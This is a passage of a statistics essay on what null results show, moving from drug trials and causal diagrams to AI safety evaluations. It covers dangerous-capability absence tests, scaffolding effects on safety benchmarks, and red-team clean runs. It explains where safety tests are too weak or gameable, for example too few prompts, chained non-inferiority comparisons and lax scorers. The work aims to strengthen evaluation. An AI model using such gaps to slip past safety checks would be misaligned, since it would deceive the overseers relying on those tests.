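The problem looks much worse for researchers who want to recover a whole diagram from data. Uhler and colleagues generated random diagrams and drew each arrow's strength uniformly from −1 to 1. They counted a near-violation if, for any choice of other variables to hold fixed, any two variables with an open route between them had a correlation weaker than some threshold. With ten variables, each linked to two others on average, nearly all diagrams had a near-violation at a threshold of 0.1. About 90% had one at 0.01, and about 70% had one at 0.001.

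Ten variables make 45 pairs, and for each pair there are 256 ways of choosing which of the other eight to hold fixed. That makes 11,520 correlations, and a single one near zero can be enough to count against the diagram, so these figures do not mean that 90% of causal effects are invisible. The result is a problem for methods such as the PC algorithm, which builds a diagram by testing many of these correlations. It matters much less for a trial of one drug and one illness.

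Many of the near-violations also have nothing to do with cancellation. In a tree, a diagram with only one route between any two variables, no routes can cancel, but a weak arrow can still produce a weak correlation. Uhler and colleagues prove that for a tree with p variables and a threshold of λ, the share with near-violations is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1)

With ten variables and a threshold of 0.1, this share is 61%. Excluding weak arrows reduced it sharply for trees but hardly changed it for diagrams with many alternative routes, where strong effects can cancel one another. So the more routes connect two variables, the less we can rely on a strong effect to produce an association.

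In 2024, a member of an online forum tried a simpler simulation of how often causation comes without correlation. It used about 200 random linear models of each size from 4 to 16 variables. The share of causal relations without correlation grew with the size of the model, and the forum member guessed that it would eventually approach 100%.

However, the author counted a relation as hidden if its correlation was weaker than the strongest correlation between any two variables that did not cause each other. Two such variables can be very strongly correlated if they share a cause. A reader gave the example of vehicle registration fees in California and electric car ownership in Seattle, which both depend on the price of electric cars. Their correlation might be strong, but it doesn't affect whether we can detect an effect of rainfall on Seattle's electricity prices. The simulation therefore showed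 that many causal relations produce weaker correlations than a strong common cause does, but that doesn't make those relations hard to detect.

Another reader objected that real causes do not come from a random number generator. This objection also applies to the models in Uhler and colleagues and to the 5% calculated above. Uhler and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on drawing the strengths evenly. Near-violations become more common if most effects are weak and rarer if most are strong.

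### What the inference rests on

The measure-zero argument has another gap. If a, b and c vary continuously, exact cancellation has probability zero, but so does having no causal path at all. The treatment is unconnected to the outcome only if a is exactly zero and b or c is too. In the cube, these combinations form two straight lines within the surface of cancelling combinations, and they take up even less room than the rest of that surface. Volume alone therefore gives us no reason to prefer "no path" to "two paths that cancel".

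People prefer "no path" because they think it has a real chance of being true before they see any data. Suppose we give it a prior probability of 50% and spread the other 50% over connected models as before. A study then finds that the total effect is within 0.05 of zero. This was certain if there is no connection and had a 5% chance otherwise, so the probability of no connection rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

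The table below repeats this calculation for other starting points. The last column gives the chance that there are two opposing paths, each stronger than 0.2, when the total is within 0.05 of zero.

| Prior probability of no connection | If the total is within 0.05 | If the total is within 0.005 | Strong opposing paths (total within 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% | 14% |
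| 1% | 17% | 67% | 38% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The data are the same in every row, so the differences down each column come entirely from the prior. Better data can make up for a sceptical prior, as the third column shows, unless that prior is zero. But reducing the range from 0.05 to 0.005 takes a study about a hundred times larger.

The answer also depends on the assumption about connected models. If a, b and c lay between −0.2 and 0.2, a quarter of connected models would have totals within 0.05 of zero, and a 50% prior would rise only to 80%. But the indirect effect could then be no larger than 0.04, so strong opposing paths could not explain a null result.

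A prior of 50% is reasonable for many questions. A researcher testing whether a vaccine causes some unrelated disorder, with no known mechanism, may well think that no connection is most likely. A precise null result should then make them confident that there is none. In Hesslow's example, we already know that the pill prevents pregnancy and that pregnancy causes thrombosis, so the prior probability of no path is practically zero, and a null result should not raise it. Halsey, who thinks that true effects outside count data are hardly ever exactly zero, would give "no path" a low prior in almost every case. On that view, a null result supports only the claim that the total effect is small.

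## Claiming that an effect is smaller than a stated margin

Researchers who doubt that any true effect is exactly zero can still conclude from a precise null result that the effect is too small to matter. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) explains to psychologists how a test can reject effects large enough to matter. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend the same approach to life scientists, who they think use it too rarely. The method comes from pharmacology, where companies often want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

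To use it, researchers must first choose an equivalence margin, which is the largest effect that would still be too small to matter.

### Two one-sided tests

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the margin, then checks whether the data reject that assumption. A small or noisy study therefore can't show that the effect is smaller than the margin just by failing to detect an effect.

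Let D be the true difference in illness rate between the drug and the placebo in the invented trial, and suppose that a difference of less than 2 percentage points would not matter. The usual equivalence test is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". It has two null hypotheses:

D ≤ −2 (the drug prevents at least two illnesses per hundred people)

D ≥ 2 (the drug causes at least two illnesses per hundred people)

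For each one, the researchers measure how far the observed difference is from the margin, in standard errors:

z₁ = (observed difference + 2) / standard error

z₂ = (observed difference − 2) / standard error

The researchers reject the first hypothesis at the 5% level if z₁ is above 1.645, and the second if z₂ is below −1.645. If they reject both, they conclude that D is between −2 and 2. In the trial with 10,000 people per arm, the standard error is 0.424 points, so the z-values are 4.7 and −4.7 and they reject both hypotheses. In the trial with 100 per arm, the z-values are 0.47 and −0.47. Each test then has a p-value of 0.32, and they can reject neither hypothesis.

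The study passes both tests exactly when its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test cuts 5% off one end. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because D cannot be both above 2 and below −2, so at most one of the two rejections can be a mistake. The 90% interval is about ±0.7 points for the large trial and ±7 for the small one.

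Lakens points out that researchers can test a study's result both for a difference from zero and for equivalence, which gives four possible outcomes. The table below shows each with a margin of 2 points.

| People per arm | Illness rate, placebo and drug | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% and 10% | −0.7 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
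| 10,000 | 10% and 11% | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10% and 13% | 2.3 to 3.7 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 10% and 10% | −7.0 to 7.0 | No | No |

In the second row, the drug has a real effect that is too small to matter by the chosen standard. The last row is the inconclusive case.

Researchers can also calculate in advance how many people they need. If the true difference is zero and they want an 80% chance of passing, the number per arm is

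n = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 3,850

The calculation uses 1.282 because the estimate can fall outside the margin on either side, so the 20% chance of failure is split between the two ends. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of people needed per arm to about 15,400. The trial also has to be larger if the drug has a small effect. If the drug raises the illness rate by 1 point, the researchers need about 11,600 people per arm to show that the rise is less than 2 points.

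### When only harm matters

A safety claim doesn't need to rule out a benefit, so researchers can drop the first hypothesis and test only whether the drug causes at least two more illnesses per hundred people. This is a non-inferiority test, and the trial passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below 2. If the true difference is zero, the trial needs about 2,780 people per arm for an 80% chance of passing, roughly a quarter fewer than TOST.

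A series of non-inferiority tests can hide a gradual decline. Suppose a developer compares each new version of an AI model only with the previous one and allows safety to fall by up to 2 points. If every version is 1.5 points less safe than the last, each can pass a large enough test, but after five updates the model will be 7.5 points less safe than the original. Comparing every version with the original would avoid this.

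### When the outcome never occurs

The limit of about 3% for a model that fails all of 100 attempts at a task comes from a short calculation. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The evaluators can reject any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. The upper bound is the value that makes it exactly 5%:

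(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. The bound falls below 1% after 299 failures in a row, below one in a thousand after 2,995, and below one in a million after about 3 million.

This standard is demanding because it allows no successes in 299 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would pass only 74% of the time. Evaluators can instead plan for 473 attempts and allow one success, which also supports a limit of 1%. The same model would then pass 92% of the time.

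In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test. Evaluators start by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. They call the capability absent only if the results let them reject that assumption, so "absent" means that the success rate is below the threshold, not necessarily zero.

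Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, in which evaluators check the results after every attempt and stop once the evidence is strong enough. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. At each check, the evaluators compare how probable the results so far would be at two success rates, such as 0.1% and 1%. A failure is about 1.009 times as probable at the lower rate, and a success is a tenth as probable. To match the error rates of the 473-attempt plan, the evaluators could stop once the results were 18.4 times as probable at the lower rate, which takes 322 failures in a row. The evaluators have to choose the stopping rule in advance, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping when the results look favorable would make false reassurance more common.

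Testing for many capabilities also makes false reassurance more common. If a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 independent capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will wrongly clear it. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then requires 597 failures in a row instead of 299 to support a bound of 1%.

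Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support the policy claims made alongside them. Even if a model fails 50 out of 50 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 5.8%, so 50 attempts cannot support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

All these bounds assume that the attempts are independent and come from the same set of tasks as the cases the evaluators care about. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, asking it 299 times gives no more information than asking once. Barnett and Thiergart accept statistical predictions about other questions from the same set, but point out that real tasks do not come from standardised test sets. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, also at ICML, study when tests on part of a family of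 tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family. They find that when the tests come from several environments, the number required depends on a measure of how far apart the environments are. A bound from one environment therefore cannot simply be applied to another.

### Margins in studies of AI models

Most safety tests question an AI model directly, but companies often run models inside a scaffold, software that calls the model several times and combines the outputs. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change how safe models appear. The study covers six models and four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and appropriate refusal. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second added a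 critic, which was the same model with different instructions. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the answers.

Before collecting data, Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both drops were statistically significant, but their 90% intervals, −1.19 to −0.30 points and −1.37 to −0.28 points, were inside the margin, so both count as negligible by the registered standard. With a margin of 1 point, neither would have. Map-reduce lowered the safety rate by 7.3 points, far outside the margin.

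When Gringras looked at each benchmark separately, only four of the 12 comparisons were equivalent within 2 points. In four of the other eight, safety fell by clearly more than 2 points, and the largest drop was 19 points, for map-reduce on common misconceptions. In three, the scaffold made answers safer by enough that the interval crossed the upper margin. In the last, map-reduce on sycophancy, the interval ran from −1.54 to 2.07, less than a tenth of a point past the upper margin. If the question is only whether a scaffold makes models at least 2 points less safe, the same intervals would rule that out in eight of the 12 comparisons.

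A developer may also compress a model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, and claim that it performs as well as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from research papers, model documentation and software vendors. None stated a margin in advance or came with the answers to individual questions in the tasks the claim relied on, and five gave too little information for readers to assess them numerically. Singh calls the claims poorly supported but does not say that any are false.

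Because both models usually answer the same questions, the precision of the comparison depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If this happens on a share d of the questions, and the margin is m, Singh calculates the number of questions needed as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

This usually requires far fewer questions than treating the two sets of answers as independent samples. At the typical rate of disagreement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Singh's formula gives 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points, instead of 7,727.

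In one example, Singh compared two compression methods on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems one method was right and the other wrong. The formula gives 2,730 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. That is too few for TOST, because the formula uses 0.842 where Lakens's uses 1.282, and so accounts for the chance of failing only one of the two one-sided tests. With 2,730 questions and no true difference, TOST would pass only about 60% of the time, and an 80% chance would take about 3,780. Singh's number is right for the one-sided claim that one method is less than 2 points worse than the other, but 1,000 questions were too few for either claim.

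Researchers can also report the smallest margin that their data support, instead of choosing one beforehand. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether language models can report changes to their own internal workings. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight models while they processed a task, then asked them whether anything had changed. In sham runs, the models got the same question after no alteration. The score was the probability that a model gave a stronger report of a change in an altered run than in a sham run, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%.

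The largest data set had 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, and the score was about 50.07%. When the estimate is above 50%, the smallest margin that passes TOST is

(estimate − 50%) + 1.645 × standard error

This came to about 0.11 percentage points, while a margin of 0.10 narrowly failed (p = 0.081). Ferrara argues that a monitoring system could not use an advantage this small, about one more correct ordering in every thousand. Stating the margin is much more informative than saying that the models did not perform significantly better than chance.

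But the bound covers only chance variation under one scoring rule. Ferrara left out pairs with unreadable answers. Counting those answers as showing no sign of detection would have shifted a related measure by 32 times its original estimate and made it negative. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters far more here than the 0.11-point margin would suggest, though the shift isn't evidence that the models can introspect.

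Ferrara also checked the method itself on a model trained to report the alterations. The model made no mistakes in 100 altered and 100 sham runs. Resampling the data, the usual way to compute a confidence interval, gave an interval of zero width because there were no errors to resample. Ferrara therefore used the zero-failure bound and reported that the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

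### Is the margin arbitrary?

A common objection to equivalence tests is that researchers can choose whatever margin they like. Tomek and colleagues reply that the choice always depends on context, and that stating and justifying a margin at least lets others criticise it. They give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle, possibly by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that pH would have to fall by about 0.3 units to halve the force, so researchers could set a margin of 0.1 units. If the drug changes pH by less than that, acidity alone is probably not the explanation.

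Some fields have a standard margin. Drug regulators accept two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels in the blood lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The standard range keeps companies from choosing a more convenient one for each product, although someone still had to decide that differences within it were acceptable.

If neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to study reliably. With 100 people per group, this is about 0.41 standard deviations. Because this margin depends on what a study can rule out rather than on which effects are too small to matter, smaller studies get wider margins. A laboratory that can study only 28 people per group would have a margin of 0.8 standard deviations, so it could call a conventionally large effect negligible.

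Researchers repeating a study can use the original to set their margin. Lakens discusses an experiment in which people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgements than a control group. A later team repeated it with more people and found average scores of 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. They set their margin at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, which Lakens gives as 0.384 points. The two tests had p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the team could reject effects that large. A smaller effect might still exist, but the original study would have had less than a 33% chance of detecting it.

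A margin is harder to defend if researchers choose it after seeing the data. Someone who saw the interval of ±7 points from the small drug trial could set a margin of 8 and declare the drug and placebo equivalent. Pawel and colleagues dealt with this by trying many margins. Ferrara's method goes further by reporting the smallest margin that would pass, which depends only on the data and the chosen confidence level. For the two drug trials, these margins would be about 0.7 and 7 points, and readers could compare them with their own standards. But an author who has seen the number can still be tempted to call it negligible.

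The same margin can also mean different things depending on the starting safety rate, as Gringras acknowledges. If a model's safety rate falls from 70% to 68%, unsafe answers increase by about 7%. If it falls from 98% to 96%, they double. A margin of 2 points might be reasonable in the first case and far too wide in the second. For rare harms, a margin on the ratio of the two unsafe-answer rates may make more sense.

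### A small average can have large parts

Even a well-chosen margin limits only the net effect that the researchers tested. The drug that harms carriers of the gene variant and protects everyone else would pass the 2-point test in the large trial. Gringras found similar offsetting effects in real data. The critic scaffold changed the overall safety rate by only 0.8 points, but lowered the score for social bias by 7.6 points and raised the score for common misconceptions by 4.1. On sycophancy, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, while the average across models hardly changed.

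Singh found the same problem in individual questions. In public data comparing compressed models with their originals, accuracy was identical in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Identical accuracy may satisfy a user who cares about the average, but it may not satisfy one who relied on the original model for particular questions.

Researchers can set a margin for each group or benchmark and test each one separately, but this takes much more data. If the 10,000 people in each arm of the drug trial belong to ten equal groups, the 90% interval for each group is about ±2.2 points. That is too wide to show equivalence within 2 points in any group, even though the trial as a whole showed it easily.

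An average can hide a large effect on a few patients even when no opposite effect in other patients offsets it. The large trial is compatible with a net increase in illness of 0.7 percentage points. If the drug affects only 1% of patients, it could raise their risk by as much as 70 percentage points.

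## Weighing how far a null result shifts the odds

An equivalence test gives a yes-or-no answer about a margin. Under the fourth view, we express how much a null result should change our minds as a number, and multiply the odds that the effect exists by that number. If the number is close to 1, the result is almost no evidence, and if it is close to zero, the result almost rules the effect out.

### Bayes' rule for odds

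Let H be the claim that the effect exists and N the null result. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H after the result:

P(H | N) = P(N | H) × P(H) / P(N)

The same rule gives the probability that the effect doesn't exist. If we divide the first equation by the second, P(N) cancels out:

odds of H after N = odds of H before N × P(N | H) / P(N | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its top is the chance of missing a real effect, and its bottom is the chance of a null result when there is no effect, which is 95% for a standard significance test.

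The drug trial with 100 people per arm had an 81% chance of missing a five-point rise in illness, so its null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 / 0.95 = 0.85. This changes even odds to 0.85 to 1, the drop from 50% to 46% calculated earlier. The trial with 10,000 per arm had a 36% chance of missing a one-point rise. Its null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.38 for that effect, which lowers a probability of 50% to about 27%.

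These figures are based only on the result being non-significant, but the estimate itself provides more information. In the small trial, an estimate of exactly zero is about half as probable if the drug causes a five-point rise as if it does nothing, so a 50% probability of the rise falls to 33%. A null result can even be evidence for an effect. If the drug arm had had eight more illnesses than the placebo arm, the result would still have been non-significant, but it would have been several times more probable with the rise than without it.

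### Missing fossils

The philosopher Elliott Sober applied this reasoning to the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. His main example was a search for fossils intermediate between two living species. Finding one would support the claim that the species have a common ancestor. By the proof given earlier, failing to find one must therefore count against that claim, at least slightly. Strevens (2008) calls this the "risk principle" in his reply to Sober, *Objective Evidence and Absence*.

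How much a null result counts depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. If an intermediate species never existed, an expedition is certain not to find its fossils. If the species did exist and the expedition had a 1% chance of finding a fossil, the likelihood ratio for finding none is 0.99, so the odds that the species existed hardly change. With a 90% chance, the ratio would be 0.1, and the odds would fall to a tenth of what they were. A genuine fossil would settle the question in either case. Sober therefore thought that the slogan was false but often nearly true, because searches like this usually have little chance of success.

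Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan to geologists in the 1890s. One of them, Henry Howorth, doubted that a glacier had carried some foreign boulders to England, because he saw no ridge of the debris that glaciers leave behind. Thomas Sheppard answered him with the slogan and credited it to Dugald Bell. But two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He denied that the sea had once covered a particular area of land, because it would have left traces in innumerable places. His argument is good by Sober's standard if he was right about how many traces to expect.

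Strevens objects that scientists may agree that a failed search is evidence against the species having existed but disagree about how strong that evidence is. To say how probable a failed search would be if the species had existed, they need to know where it lived, how often it fossilised and whether the fossils lie where the expedition dug. Their guesses will differ, and the strength of the evidence matters for deciding whether to give up on the species or keep digging. Strevens suggests interpreting "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as the claim that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence.

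This problem is less serious in a randomised trial, because once researchers specify an effect size, they can use the number of patients and the illness rate to work out roughly how probable each estimate is. It is much more serious in tests of AI models, where evaluators rarely know how often their methods would reveal a skill that a model has.

Brewer has a different objection. Some geologists infer that plate tectonics started less than about a billion years ago because certain rocks it forms are almost absent from older layers. Such old rocks may not have survived, so on Sober's account their absence is weak evidence. Brewer thinks geologists should still treat it as evidence, because doing so leads them to investigate whether the rocks would have survived. But a hypothesis can be worth investigating without being probable. Robert Stern, the geologist in Brewer's main example, also argues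 that the rocks would have survived. If he is right, their absence is strong evidence on Sober's account too.

### A Bayes factor for the drug trials

The likelihood ratios above compare no effect with an effect of one specific size. Researchers rarely know what size to expect, so they often use a Bayes factor, which averages over a range of sizes. Here, a factor above 1 favours no effect, as in Pawel and colleagues' analysis of the cancer replications.

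For the two drug trials, the calculation is short. If the true effect is zero, the estimate follows a normal distribution around zero whose standard deviation is the standard error, s. Suppose that if there is an effect, its size also follows a normal distribution around zero, with standard deviation t. The estimate then varies for two reasons, the size of the effect and chance, and its standard deviation is √(s² + t²). The height of a normal curve at its centre is inversely proportional to its standard deviation, so for an estimate of exactly zero

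Bayes factor = √(s² + t²) / s = √(1 + t²/s²)

The standard error was 4.24 percentage points in the small trial and 0.424 in the large one. If t is 5 points, about two-thirds of the possible effects are smaller than 5 points in either direction. (This is an approximation, since a drug cannot lower a rate of 10% by more than 10 points.)

| Spread of possible effects (t) | Bayes factor, 100 per arm | Bayes factor, 10,000 per arm |
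|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 points | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 5 points | 1.5 | 11.8 |
| 20 points | 4.8 | 47 |

Halsey cites a convention that a factor of 3 is moderate evidence for no effect and a factor of 10 is strong evidence. With t at 5 points, the large trial gives strong evidence and the small trial gives almost none, although both estimates are zero. Someone who began with even odds should be 92% confident after the large trial that the drug has no net effect, but only 61% after the small one. Someone who began with a 10% probability of no effect would reach only 57% after the large trial.

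The factor also depends on the estimate. If the drug arm of the large trial had 0.8 points more illness than the placebo arm, the p-value would be about 0.06 and the result would still be null, but the factor would fall from 11.8 to about 2. If the difference were 0.85 points, the p-value would be just below 0.05. A significance test would reject the hypothesis of no effect, but the Bayes factor would still favour it by a factor of about 1.6. The two methods give different results because many effects in the assumed range are much larger than 0.85 points and fit the data even worse than zero does.

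Published null results vary just as much in strength. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* (Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues, 2018) calculated Bayes factors for 43 null results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015. On average they were strong evidence for no effect, much stronger than Altman and Bland's complaints about the journal's 1970s trials might suggest. The p-value did not reliably predict the strength of the evidence, and sample size predicted it better but still imperfectly. In an invented classroom experiment with 40 students, *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* (Leppink, O’Sullivan and Winston, 2017) obtains a p-value of 0.36 and a Bayes factor of only 2.32 for no difference.

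*A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* gives figures for 35 fertility trials. The data favoured no effect by more than 3 to 1 in 22 of them and favoured an effect by more than 3 to 1 in eight. The other five were inconclusive.

### The choice of alternative

Critics object that researchers can get almost any Bayes factor by changing the effects they compare with zero. In the table above, the large trial's factor ranges from 1.5 to 47 from the same data. Assuming a wide range of possible effects favors the hypothesis of no effect, because the range includes many large effects that the data contradict. Even the small trial seems to give moderate evidence if t is 20 points, but that evidence counts only against effects that nobody expected.

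Klauer, Meyer-Grant and Kellen (2024), in *On Bayes factors for hypothesis tests*, find this problem in the default settings of common software. One default assigns a 10.5% probability to effects larger than six standard deviations, though 0.8 standard deviations is conventionally a large effect. It also treats zero as the most likely effect size even assuming there is an effect, which makes the two hypotheses hard to tell apart.

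They propose alternatives that concentrate on effects of a size the researcher names in advance. One type, the moment prior, assigns almost no probability to very small effects. For the drug trials, a simple version with peaks at plus and minus 2 points gives a Bayes factor of about 42 for the large trial and 1.2 for the small one. The table's alternative with a spread of 2 points gave only 4.8 for the large trial because it included many effects too small for the trial to distinguish from zero. The small trial is uninformative under both alternatives.

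Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, argues that the alternative hypothesis should come from the theory under test. He thinks it is often easier to say what effects a theory predicts than to name the smallest effect that would matter, as an equivalence test requires. If a theory predicts a rise of about five points, the large trial is overwhelming evidence against it. No trial can refute a theory that predicts only that there may be some effect, of any size.

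In Halsey's imaginary study of hormone levels in finches, the observed difference is 1.35 times as probable under no effect as under one precise alternative effect size, and 11.02 times as probable as under another that is more than twice as large. Both ratios are correct, because each compares no effect with a different alternative. Halsey also warns that a ratio compares only the hypotheses chosen for it, and a third might fit the data better than either.

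The objection is right that a single Bayes factor means little without its alternative. But having to choose an alternative doesn't make the method arbitrary, just as having to choose a margin doesn't make equivalence tests arbitrary. Pawel and colleagues recommend that researchers who know the subject fix the alternative before they see the data. They also varied the alternative in their study of cancer replications, and found that more than one of the 15 pairs would pass only if the alternative allowed for unreasonably large effects. Readers who disagree with a published alternative can calculate their own Bayes factor if the paper reports the estimate and its standard error.

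### Clean runs in red-team tests

In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur, who works in the research group of the security company APIsec, applied likelihood ratios to red-team tests of AI models. Her "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. For an evaluator hoping to show that a model is safe, the best possible result is a clean run, in which no prompt produces a harmful answer.

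Suppose a risky model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts and an acceptable model does so for a smaller share q. The risky model passes one prompt with probability 1 − p and the acceptable model with probability 1 − q. If the prompts are independent, the likelihood ratio for n clean prompts is

[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]^n

With p at 0.1% and q at 0.05%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds that the model is the risky one by about 0.9995. Over 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, this gives the ratio of 0.77 mentioned earlier. An evaluator who started at 50% would still think there was a 44% chance that the model was the risky one. With p at 1% and q at 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are enough to cut the odds tenfold.

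The number of prompts needed is roughly the natural logarithm of the desired factor divided by the difference between the two rates. Kaur's figures show how quickly it grows when harm is rarer:

| Harm rates compared | Prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

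How far a null result must shift the odds depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts with even odds that a model is risky and thinks releasing a risky model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the odds must fall a hundredfold before release is the better choice. Kaur concludes that existing tests can be adequate for common harms but are far too short for rare ones. Even a null result from 100,000 independent prompts could not halve the odds if the risky model's harm rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. She doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare.

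The ratio also depends on the choice of alternative. If the acceptable model never gives a harmful answer, q is zero, and the ratio for 520 clean prompts is 0.999^520 = 0.59 instead of 0.77. The same clean run then looks like stronger evidence of safety, because 0.1% is further from zero than from 0.05%. But this compares the risky model with a perfect one, and a clean run would barely distinguish a perfect model from one with a rate of 0.05%.

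An evaluator who averages over possible harm rates faces the same problem as in the drug trial. If the evaluator compares a rate of exactly zero with a rate equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, 520 clean prompts give a Bayes factor of 521 in favour of zero. If the alternative covers only rates from 0% to 1%, the factor is about 5, and if it covers only rates up to 0.1%, it is about 1.3. The first factor is so large almost entirely because the clean prompts rule out models that often give harmful answers.

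Kaur calculates that when the risky model's rate of harmful answers is 1% and the acceptable model's is 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is 1.4 times as much evidence (on a logarithmic scale) as a single harmful answer. This is less surprising than it sounds, because both results favour the acceptable model. We would expect about five harmful answers from the risky model and two or three from the acceptable one, so a single harmful answer is fewer than expected from either. As Kaur notes, one harmful answer in 520 prompts counts against the model only if the risky model's rate is below about 0.27%, with the acceptable model's rate still half of that.

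### Better tests or longer tests

The formula also covers tests in which experts adapt their attacks to the model's answers. Here p is the chance that the whole attack succeeds against a risky model, and q is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If p is 90% and q is 10%, a failed attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, which divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. In the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts.

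This works because the attack would very probably have succeeded against a risky model and failed against an acceptable one. A high success rate against risky models is not enough. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, failure is equally unlikely for both, and the ratio is 1 however often the evaluators repeat the attack. If it succeeds 90% of the time against risky models and 85% against acceptable ones, five failures cut the odds that the model is risky 7.6-fold, which is less than a single failure of the original attack would.

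Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the calculation, and nobody has measured them for a real attack. To estimate p, evaluators need a positive control, such as a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but rarely report how often their tests catch them. Estimating q may be harder, because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. If evaluators can only put an upper limit on q, they can still use it to calculate the minimum evidence that a failed attack provides.

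### Scoring, independence and real use

Like the zero-failure bound, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which matters especially for adaptive attacks. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last answer, has made one attempt and must start from scratch to make another.

The calculation also needs a fixed rule for what counts as harmful. A rule that includes borderline answers raises the measured harm rates, so the evaluator may need fewer prompts, but the conclusion is about a broader category of harm. A scorer who misses harmful answers lowers the measured rates. If the scorer catches only half of them, the rates of 1% and 0.5% become 0.5% and 0.25%, and 458 clean prompts cut the odds about threefold instead of tenfold.

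The test prompts must also represent the requests that people will send after release. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real requests. This is a problem for claims about ordinary use. However, the test prompts are meant to imitate attacks, and Kaur had no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

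## Would the test have detected the effect?

How much a null result should lower the odds that an effect or capability exists depends mostly on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that the test would detect it if it were there. Evaluators of AI models usually have to guess the sensitivity, and two people who guess differently can draw very different conclusions from the same null result.

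### What a failed search leaves

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous skill, and the model then fails their test for it. Out of 100 models with that same chance, 30 would have the skill. If the test detects the skill in 90% of the models that have it, three of those 30 fail. The 70 models without the skill also fail, so three of the 73 failing models have the skill, or about 4%. If the test detects the skill in only 20% of the models that have it, 24 of the 30 fail, so 24 of the 94 failing models have the skill, or about 26%.

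If the starting probability is P and the sensitivity is s, and the test never credits a model with a skill it lacks, the probability that remains after a failure is

P × (1 − s) / [P × (1 − s) + 1 − P]

| Sensitivity | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 26% | 65% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 54% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |

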